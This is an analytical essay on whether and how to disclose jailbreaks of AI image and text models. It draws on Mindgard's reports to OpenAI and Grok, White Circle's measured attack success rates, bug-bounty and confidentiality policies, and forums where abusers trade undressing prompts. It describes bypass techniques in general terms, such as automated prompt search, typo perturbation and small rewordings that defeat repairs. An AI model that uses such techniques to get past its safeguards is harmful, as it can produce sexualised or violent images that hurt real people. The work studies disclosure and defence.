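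One of the two readers who couldn't reproduce the result had used a private browser window and received only a message that there was no image. Two failures are weak evidence against the result, because if a prompt succeeds once in ten tries, two people who each try it once will both fail 81 per cent of the time. If Mindgard had reported how many times it ran the neutral prompt and how many violent pictures it got, its critics in the June argument could have judged whether their own failures were surprising.

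An output shows that the system as a whole failed, but not which part. Several readers concluded that OpenAI must have no filter on finished pictures, reasoning that even a small classifier would have caught these. But OpenAI had described such a filter in April. It might have missed the picture, scored it just under the limit, or not run on that request.

One commenter asked why anyone should expect a model to share human interests if it had learned from countless images of people being degraded. Another replied that a model can learn that houses burn down without wanting to burn one. The reply seems right, though limited. Mindgard's pictures are evidence of what the model learned and what the filters missed, but they provide very little evidence of what it would do if given control of something important.

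### Counting instead of choosing

A hand-picked screenshot doesn't show how often an attack works, and the obvious remedy is to measure it. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) did this for several commercial image generators in *RISE*, a paper named after the program they built to search for jailbreaks automatically. They work for White Circle, an AI security company.

White Circle first found that many published success rates are wrong. Researchers usually use another program to check whether an image breaks the rules, and these programs often flag innocent pictures or miss explicit ones. In one run of an earlier attack on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023, the usual detector counted successes on 17 of 33 prompts. Under White Circle's stricter scoring, only 3 of the run's 990 attempts produced a violation. *SneakyPrompt*, which had obtained sexual images from DALL·E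 2 in 2023, produced none from DALL·E 3 that a human reviewer confirmed. White Circle's version of *JANUS* also produced none, though the team had to rebuild that program without the original code or starting prompts.

A rate is better evidence than a screenshot only if the scoring is reliable. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to make their scoring reliable by labelling about 1,300 images by hand and writing strict definitions for an automated judge. For their main results on nudity, they counted only images that human reviewers had confirmed as explicit. The reviewers rejected 35 to 45 per cent of the successes the automated judge had reported on the three main generators. All the reviewers belonged to the research team, which is a weakness in a study by a company that sells security, but their corrections lowered the company's own headline figures.

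After that correction, the attacks succeeded for 13.3 per cent of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5 per cent on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Each prompt got three tries and counted as a success if at least one image broke the rules, so the share of individual images that broke the rules was the same or lower. For Nano Banana 2, that share was between 3.2 per cent, if every successful prompt produced one violating image, and 9.5 per cent, if every one produced three.

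The figures also come from a skilled attack. The program had already made 2,500 image requests to each generator to find approaches that worked, and the rates come from its five best. During the search, the success rates were 5.7 per cent for Nano Banana 2 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-Image-2. An ordinary customer who never tries to get around the rules would presumably see far fewer explicit images. EURweb, an entertainment news site, sensibly told its readers that the percentages weren't the odds of getting an explicit picture by accident.

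Other outlets were less careful. Infobae reported that OpenAI's image generators had produced explicit content in 13 per cent of attempts, but that figure was for DALL·E 3 alone, the oldest of the three. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 did so about a quarter as often.

### When newer models do worse

White Circle also tested the new image models that OpenAI and Google released after its original tests. EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time on Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5 per cent on its predecessor. They succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3 per cent on GPT-Image-2. These tests also used the rule of one violating image in three.

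These results appear to conflict with OpenAI's own September figures, which showed the new versions presenting unsafe sexual images less often than the old one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that the new safeguards rest on the same foundations as the previous ones, with additions. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because OpenAI used prompts that it had chosen, while White Circle's program kept searching until it found prompts that worked. A company can get better at stopping the requests it already knows about and still become more vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The tests may also have covered different safeguards, because White Circle sent its requests through the developer interface and OpenAI was describing ChatGPT.

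Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report, gives two explanations that White Circle considered. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's, or the companies may have prioritized new abilities over protection. White Circle hasn't shown that either is correct. Luck could also explain part of the gap, since an automated search may find better attacks in one run than in the next. OpenAI and Google did not initially reply when the news site Ars Technica asked them about the results.

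Even with these doubts, the two rates from the same test suggest that the upgrade to Nano Banana 2.1 made explicit images about twice as likely. Customers could not learn this from a single explicit image, which would show only that the new model can fail, as the older version already could.

### Nudity compared with violence and hate

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other kinds of prohibited image, so they could check directly whether success with nudity predicts success with something worse. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

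| Prohibited content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hateful or dehumanising images | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

On GPT-Image-2, nudity was the hardest of the five kinds of content to obtain, and each of the others got through at least twice as often. Someone who published a nude image from that model and warned that it could produce worse would have been right, and might even have understated the problem. On DALL·E 3, the same warning would have been badly wrong about self-injury, which almost never got through. The order of difficulty differed between products, so nobody could have inferred it from a single nude image.

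The figures for violence, hate, self-injury and suicide are rougher than those for nudity. Human reviewers agreed with each other less, partly because judging such pictures depends on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood. In all but one case the team estimated the true rate from a sample instead of checking every flagged picture. It also had to use a different AI model to write the prompts for violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3. These problems probably don't explain a difference as large as 47 per cent against 0.9 per cent, but they make smaller gaps unreliable, such as the rate for suicide being half a point below that for nudity on Nano Banana 2.

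The table also shows that two picture generators, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, blocked nudity more successfully than gore, while DALL·E 3 did the opposite. These results cast some doubt on the idea that companies guard sexual content lightly, though that may be true of Anthropic and written erotica. All five rows concern offensive pictures, so they can't show how well a company protects information about weapons.

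### Publishing the program

White Circle's release choices show how a measured rate changes the argument over publication. Its paper includes a few redacted images as illustrations but withholds the successful prompts, the attack strategies and the unsafe images. The team said it would publish the code for rerunning the tests and its definitions of nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but would withhold its definitions of hate and suicide because it thought people were more likely to misuse them.

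Infobae reported that the company wanted developers to be able to repeat the tests and strengthen their safeguards, and that it had shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, complained that the laboratories test their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards, and he called on governments to require outside testing. His criticism is valid even though White Circle might well win business from such a rule.

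Releasing the code would answer the main objection to a bare statistic, because sceptics could run the test themselves. It would also reveal more than the list of withheld items suggests. Withholding the prompts would then stop only people who want something to copy and paste, because anyone with the skill and money to run the program could use it to find working prompts. Shilov stressed that the program needs only freely available models.

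### The Fable 5 dispute

A demonstrator can avoid having to infer a weapons risk from a sexual output by publishing evidence about the dangerous subject itself. Pliny the Liberator tried this in June 2026, when he posted screenshots on X and said that Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 had given him useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Readers couldn't easily settle the matter from screenshots, because an answer about explosives could be anything from school chemistry to a usable recipe, and most people can't tell the difference.

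A separate finding had reached the White House at about the same time. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the government's report on it at Anthropic's request, without payment. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quoted, she said Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. She thought the model was working as intended. A fix does reveal where the flaw was, so the government had some reason to worry, but this was much less serious than help with explosives. In her own account, which Willison later linked to, Moussouris identified this finding as the reason for the export control that took Fable 5 off the market.

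The public could easily have confused the two episodes. Hall wrote that Anthropic had disabled the model after "a single viral jailbreak" drew regulators' attention. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Someone who saw Pliny's screenshots and then heard about the ban could reasonably have assumed that the government acted because Fable explained how to make bombs.

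To meet Anthropic's standard in public, Pliny would have had to publish the dangerous answers in enough detail for an expert to confirm that they worked. Few defenders of publication would want him to do that. Testers can publish erotica with much less risk, which helps explain why they so often use it as proof. But companies also have less reason to guard against erotica than against recipes for explosives.

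## Whether companies repair flaws without publicity

If a private report is enough to get a company to repair a safeguard, researchers have much less reason to publish disturbing examples. Mindgard's three image reports from 2026 help test whether it is enough, because they include dates and describe similar failures at two companies.

### Mindgard's three reports

Mindgard found on 1 January that it could get nude images out of ChatGPT, and it told OpenAI on 28 January. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had fixed "a bug" and that users should no longer be able to make such images. The post doesn't date the reply, but Mindgard published on 19 February, so OpenAI took 22 days at most. Private reporting seems to have worked, though OpenAI knew that the researchers meant to publish and thanked them for telling it.

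Mindgard's February post set out its method step by step, including the wording. The firm withheld the sexualised images of public figures, to protect people whom such misuse could harm, and showed a partly covered nude of an invented person. Publishing the method would be much easier to defend if the repair had held, but by June Mindgard had found a way round it. It showed the BBC a new image as proof, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. Malwarebytes wrote that Mindgard had only tweaked the original prompt. If so, anyone else trying to get round the repair could have started from the prompt in the February post.

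OpenAI was slower to deal with the violent images. It sent only an automated reply to Mindgard's May report, but it apparently tried to block the prompt, so the private report may have had some effect before the BBC contacted the company. The BBC had published its story by 18 June, the date on Capital FM's copy, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The BBC's story included a picture with a black rectangle over the woman's head and body, but did not include the prompt.

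SpaceXAI sent an automated reply on the day Mindgard reported the Grok flaw. Mindgard lists no other reply in the 32 days before it published. The jailbreak still worked the weekend before publication, according to a video Mindgard gave Axios, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

| Flaw | Reported | Company's response | Published | Did the repair hold? |
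|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, nude images | 28 January | Repair announced within 22 days | 19 February, after 22 days | No, Mindgard had a way round it by June |
| ChatGPT, violent and sexual images | May, exact day not public | Automated reply, then new safeguards after the BBC called, within 48 days | By 18 June (BBC), after 18 to 48 days; 22 June (Mindgard), after 22 to 52 days | No, small changes to the prompt still worked |
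| Grok, violent and sexual images | 12 June | Automated reply the same day | 14 July, after 32 days | No repair announced |

The BBC got more of a response from OpenAI than Mindgard had, but the repair that followed was no more durable than the one OpenAI had made in February after a private report. These cases suggest that publicity can make a company respond, but not that it makes the company fix the problem permanently.

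### What one vendor's cases leave out

Mindgard sells the kind of testing that its reports recommend. In February it warned businesses that their own AI products are probably more exposed than OpenAI's. Its July post opens with an invitation to companies about to launch a product and ends with a free checklist. The dates it gives are still probably right, and OpenAI's statement and the BBC's reporting support parts of its account. Selection is a bigger problem, because a firm that wants attention has more reason to write about a company that ignored it than about a flaw fixed quietly in a week. Successful private reports often leave no public trace, so anyone who counts published cases will tend to underestimate how often private reporting works.

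Mindgard also judged for itself whether each repair had worked. A tester who keeps rewording a prompt will often get past a repair eventually, so even one that stops 95 people in 100 would look like a failure. White Circle's method of measuring success rates could show how much harder an attack had become, but Mindgard published no success rates from before and after the repairs.

The cases also don't show what would have happened if Mindgard had waited longer. It waited 32 days in Grok's case, fewer than the 45 that CERT used to give software companies, and SpaceXAI might have acted in August. The flaws differed too. OpenAI called the February one a bug, which suggests its engineers had something specific to fix, whereas the May report was about a general tendency that small changes in wording could bring out again.

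Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote to the same xAI address in October 2025, eight months before Mindgard did. He had found a universal jailbreak, and he attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He too got only an automated reply, according to the article on jailbreak disclosure he wrote with Gleave. So the company's silence about Grok's pictures probably wasn't a considered judgement that sexual images don't matter.

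OpenAI's record with other security firms is mixed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a prompt injection that could tamper with what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Tenable asked for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply that day. OpenAI asked for technical details a week later but had not released a fix when Tenable published.

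PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a data leak, the kind of flaw security teams expect to hear about. Bugcrowd, which screens reports for OpenAI, closed PromptArmor's report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. OpenAI had not seen the report, but once it read the published article, it confirmed the flaw and began work on a fix. Publication helped, probably because it bypassed Bugcrowd, and contacting the right engineer directly might have worked as well.

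A company can also respond quickly without publicity. When the US government received a report that Fable 5 would find and fix flaws in insecure code, Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. But the government had taken Fable 5 off the market, and few people who find a jailbreak can put that kind of pressure on a company.

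### Why bounties leave jailbreaks out

Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific problems. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and 10 of the 22 that mentioned harmful output accepted reports of it, but every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted such reports.

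The companies gave several reasons. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta objected that such problems can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that they can't be fixed directly.

Google's point about the user's own session makes sense in a security programme, which exists to stop one person from getting into another person's account. It also fits erotica that an adult requests and reads alone, but not a fake nude of a real woman, because that hurts someone outside the session.

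The objection about reproducibility is weaker than it looks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that pays for reports of prompt injections against AI agents. These attacks don't work every time either, so OpenAI requires them to succeed at least half the time. It could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks, but it excludes them from the programme, giving rude language as an example. This is understandable, since millions of people could submit reports of that kind. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Mindgard's February finding might have qualified, though an erotic story almost certainly wouldn't.

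A researcher can still send an offensive picture to OpenAI through its content-reporting form, but *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* reports no substantive reply after three weeks. Google also prefers reports made inside its products because, it says, content problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its system, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but got no acknowledgement. They could also file a legal complaint, but Google warned on the form that it might take no action. Neither route let them explain how a jailbreak worked, which is what an engineer would most need to know.

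According to Piao and colleagues, Anthropic has said it welcomes reports about model safety in Claude. But its structured jailbreak programmes cover weapons and hacking, so someone who reports a sexual jailbreak is not promised a reward or a deadline.

### What confidentiality agreements restrict

Bounties that accept jailbreaks can prevent researchers from discussing their findings later. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological-weapons jailbreaks into an ongoing private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

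Critics of nondisclosure agreements for jailbreak researchers accept that a company needs some secrecy, since a criminal could use a published jailbreak before anyone fixes the flaw. They object that the agreements last indefinitely, whereas software researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it.

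The company that receives a report of a flaw also judges how severe the flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often use unpublished criteria and have a reason to play down severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release and has contacts inside them, yet it finds that they dispute severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

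The leading developers' bounty programs seldom accept reports of sexual examples, so few researchers who find them have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who gets a model to help with a pathogen may sign an agreement, take the payment and publish nothing, while someone who gets an obscene picture can report it through a form or post it on X. Sexual examples would therefore probably be over-represented in public even if models were equally bad at refusing both kinds of request.

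Secrecy about jailbreaks can be temporary. At the start of July, Quartz (2026) reported on Anthropic's channel for submitting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, which doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about these jailbreaks than about those involving biological weapons because the government had just intervened over Fable 5, not because hacking is less dangerous.

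Together with the channel, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading these jailbreaks. It adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for availability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so a jailbreak's severity score can rise when its finder publishes it. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, and it counts a harm of publication that people who argue for the public's right to know tend to leave out. But the scale covers only hacking. There is no agreed equivalent for degrading images, and scoring those by what an attacker gains would miss most of what makes them bad.

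### What protects testers

Testing a safeguard usually means breaking the product's rules. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so Jim Nightingale arguably broke them in the course of his job. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied copyrighted work. The team withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous and relied partly on informal conversations with colleagues, so their report doesn't show how common suspensions were.

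Companies could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. It is uncertain whether tricking a chatbot counts as either, and that uncertainty alone may deter a student or a freelancer.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts. An independent body such as a university would vet applicants for this second protection, and researchers suspended by mistake would have a proper appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy and keep the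 details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues also argued that the company alone shouldn't decide who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.

The promises would cover any output that a company's rules prohibit, including sexual images. This matters because the team thought fear of reprisals was pushing researchers towards tamer work, such as testing text when testing images would reveal more. But the promises would protect only good-faith research, and the US Justice Department definition that the team adapted requires researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public. A researcher who posted a fake nude of a recognisable person as proof would have trouble meeting that requirement, however good the testing was.

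OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Piao and colleagues found that, by 2025, about two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws contained some safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of those that did not. But companies usually attach these clauses to security programmes, and a programme that excludes jailbreaks may not protect the people who find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained about this in August 2026, more than two years after the proposal.

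Asking a model for certain images is a crime in some countries even when the purpose is to test it, and companies cannot waive criminal law. The 2024 proposal therefore called on governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, their own protections for testers.

### What a company can do with one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that people kept breaking new defences within hours of release. In an experiment relevant to who needs to see a jailbreak, they tested whether a company could instead let some jailbreaks through, notice them and quickly block everything similar.

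The researchers gave each defence as few as one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests. The best defence used these imitations to retrain a classifier that screened prompts before they reached the main model. This cut the success rate of the jailbreak types used in training by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tried altered versions that weren't used in training, as a real attacker might, and their success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. With the imitations, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 1.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12 per cent without them. The classifier blocked few additional innocent requests.

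The experiment used GPT-4o and two small models that are now obsolete, and it didn't test image generators, so its numbers are weak evidence about current products. Its logic is less dated. The defence needed the exact wording of a jailbreak, and a success rate or a tactful description would not have helped. But only the people who maintain the classifier needed to see that wording. This supports sending complete examples to companies privately, and Peng and colleagues recommended responsible disclosure and bounties as ways to find jailbreaks early.

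They also explained that the approach suits only cases where each failure does limited harm, because the company learns from the first few failures and prevents the rest. A gory picture of an invented person fits that description fairly well. A fake nude of a real person doesn't, because a single picture can humiliate her before the company learns to prevent it.

The experiment can't show that companies will make the effort. OpenAI had Mindgard's prompt and still didn't block close variants of it. Nobody outside the company knows why. It may have used a cruder method, as Mindgard suspected, or images may be harder to defend than text.

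### One report for several companies

Private reporting also alerts only the company contacted, while a post on X reaches every developer at once. Mindgard had already told OpenAI about the prompt when it identified the problem in Grok on 11 June.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could share the weakness. The forms ask for 7 to 53 pieces of information, so someone who wants to warn five companies has to repeat much of the work for each one. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow later publication, but OpenAI's content-reporting form, the obvious place to send an offensive image, isn't among them. Only one of the 12 gives guidance on sexual images of children, which may be illegal to keep even as evidence.

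The team consulted 49 experts and built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. Users describe a flaw once, and the system can send the report to the developers, public agencies and databases they choose. It doesn't store reports itself. Users first indicate whether their report involves child sexual abuse material, and those who say yes get directions to the proper authorities instead of a submission form.

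People who find jailbreaks can report them to the CERT Coordination Center, where staff review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has already published a notice about at least one ChatGPT jailbreak, known as Time Bandit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent body of this kind to go further by grading jailbreaks against a common standard, giving all affected companies the same limited time to make repairs, and then helping the finder publish and take the credit. It would also publish how long each company took. The resulting record would include private reports that worked, which are missing from Mindgard's three cases.

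Mindgard could have gone to CERT in May, but the shared reporting form, FLARE-AI, didn't exist yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demonstration on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports by then, and developers can still ignore them.

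## Whether published examples help people who want to misuse models

A published jailbreak makes misuse worse only if it lets someone do something they couldn't do before, or makes it easier. Researchers call this extra ability uplift, and it depends on the reader as well as the jailbreak. A prompt that gets a model to undress women in photographs doesn't help a man who already runs an undressing program on his own computer, but it may greatly help a teenager who has only ever used ChatGPT.

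Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, came close to measuring uplift by asking an early version of ChatGPT prohibited questions with and without jailbreaks that users had shared online. It answered under 1 per cent of the questions about fraud without a jailbreak and 63 per cent on average with one. For pornography the figures were 77 and 84 per cent, so somebody who wanted written pornography hardly needed the jailbreak. The model is long obsolete, but the comparison is the right one, because an attack success rate alone doesn't show how often a model would answer without a jailbreak.

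### What the prompt, the method and the output each add

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished many kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something they could have found but had overlooked.

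A working prompt is a data hazard because anyone can paste it, whereas a general method is an idea hazard because the reader still has to work out the wording.

A picture contains no instructions, so it helps would-be abusers mostly by drawing their attention to a product that can be made to produce such images and is worth a few hours' effort. A headline does the same. Readers of the BBC's story about ChatGPT learned that its safeguards could fail, and covering the woman's body did not hide that. Text output is different, because an answer that explains how to make a weapon is itself a data hazard.

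### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to estimate whether publishing research will help attackers or defenders more. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first released only in part. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments would apply to AI.

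They ask what attackers would have discovered or learned from each other anyway, and whether attackers could use what the researcher publishes. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it themselves. A prompt that anyone can paste extends this zone to nearly everyone with an account. Code, such as the testing program White Circle planned to release, helps fewer people.

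To judge how much disclosure helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the defenders already knew about the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Schneier had used Matt Blaze's attack on master keys to argue for telling customers about flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe use the same case to show why disclosure can do little for defence, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers is much easier to fix, since one change protects every user. A model that people have already downloaded is even harder to fix than the locks.

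Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. But their main examples were imitated voices and machine-written text, which exploit habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice. A jailbreak of a hosted product is closer to a software flaw because the company can try to fix it, though its fixes seldom hold completely. Their conclusion therefore applies less strongly to jailbreaks. Their framework also leaves out benefits other than security, such as the public's right to know what a product does.

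They reject the common excuse that a publication adds little because someone else will soon publish the same thing or similar work is already available. If every researcher reasoned this way, the field would publish everything. They want researchers to ask instead what they would want everyone in the field to do. That is a good answer to a researcher racing to be first, but it seems too strict for a prompt that has been easy to find online for a year, since withholding it protects almost nobody.

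### How recipes spread

Jailbreaks do spread among people who want to abuse others. In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes one of the places WIRED found, a Reddit thread where users exchanged prompts and techniques. The thread's title described making such images as "so easy".

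The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) describes a user who asked for a picture of a woman to be altered to put her in a bikini, and another user who promptly made and posted it. The first user didn't need to learn a jailbreak because a stranger who knew one was willing to help. The number of people who copy a published prompt may therefore understate the harm, since each of them can make pictures for many others.

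Reddit later banned the forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, for breaking the site's rules, as Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) reports. The forum had been open for nearly three years, and Shen and colleagues had collected 225 jailbreaks from it in 2023.

Some groups find their own methods. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg, a reporter who had followed a Telegram group for a couple of years. Its members looked for ways around the safeguards on image generators and mostly used them to harass and abuse women. A security company's blog post probably adds little to what such a group knows, though it might save them some time.

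Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks on Reddit, the chat service Discord, websites that collect prompts, and public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, almost four-fifths did so only once, but 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later.

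One family of jailbreaks spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to those websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had explicitly asked each other not to post it publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. They evidently expected publicity to shorten the life of their jailbreak, which counts against the view that publicity only helps abusers. However, the danger to them was that the developer would find out, and a private report would also have alerted the developer.

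Shen and colleagues then released their whole collection, which included jailbreaks from invitation-only Discord servers. They had told OpenAI and four other organisations about their findings, but only one had acknowledged them by the time they submitted the paper. They accepted that the work might help people misuse models but thought awareness mattered more. The release may have helped spread jailbreaks that the original users had tried to keep within closed servers.

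### How long shared jailbreaks kept working

Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on two versions of ChatGPT. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. To see how long jailbreaks kept working, the team tried the most widely shared ones on three releases of GPT-3.5. These jailbreaks succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time on the March 2023 release, 67.1 per cent on the June release and 10.3 per cent on the November release.

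Many of the jailbreaks had therefore been available for months before OpenAI did much about them, and then most stopped working at once. The November model refused to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised these prompts. This suggests that open circulation has one advantage, since the developer can collect the prompts too.

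But small changes made many of them work again. On the November model, the most effective jailbreak succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers put typing errors into a tenth of the words, the highest success rate rose to 85.7 per cent. A published prompt can thus give someone a starting point long after the company has blocked the original wording, as also happened with Mindgard's prompts three years later.

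These studies show users copying from one another, but none traced an abusive picture to a demonstration published to prove a safety weakness. A security blog may reach fewer would-be abusers than a jailbreak forum, but a news story about the blog post may reach far more.

### Abusers who don't need a jailbreak

A jailbreak gives people little extra help if another tool will do the same thing on request. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates technology companies, tested how easy it is to find such tools on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models, and it also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that run in a web browser.

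In June 2026 they took the nine models behind the highest-ranked Spaces for editing images and asked each to undress a computer-generated woman. The request was one plain sentence with no attempt at a jailbreak. Seven models complied. They also used an AI model to review the code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs that the Space's creator had added a check on the output, and none showed signs of checks on what users typed or uploaded.

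Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model classified 73 per cent of them as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent, or about three-fifths of all the requests collected, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture.

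The 73 per cent may not be a minimum, although the researchers call it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. Hugging Face may attract an unusually large share of sexual requests, because people whom ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try it, while those who want to remove the background from a holiday photograph can use ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. Still, hundreds of requests in a week show that people find these tools without help from a security report.

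Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied finished images instead of requests. They collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual pictures of women they name or show in a photograph. They identified 24,105 images and videos. According to a commercial detector, Stable Diffusion produced 42 per cent of the fully generated images and Wan produced 66.5 per cent of the videos. Both are families of downloadable models. Few cases involved jailbroken mainstream products.

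On this evidence, perfect safeguards on ChatGPT and Gemini would have had little effect on the 4chan board. But the board is a poor place to measure how often people jailbreak chatbots. Anyone who can get a picture from a chatbot themselves doesn't need to ask a stranger for one, so these users would seldom appear in the data.

Commercial undressing services are easier still. A study covered by 404 Media found that Google, Yahoo and Bing each listed at least one route to such a tool in the first 20 results for obvious search terms. A group of 31 such websites drew about 21 million visits a month. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image. For anyone willing to search and pay, a ChatGPT jailbreak adds very little. This reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because there is no comparable market for them.

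### Whether to name the place

Research on unguarded tools can draw abusers' attention to them even when it contains no jailbreak. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledged that their report might lead abusers to Hugging Face. They decided that silence would do more harm because so many people were already using the tools and the wider public didn't know about them. They warned the company before publishing and incorporated some of its feedback.

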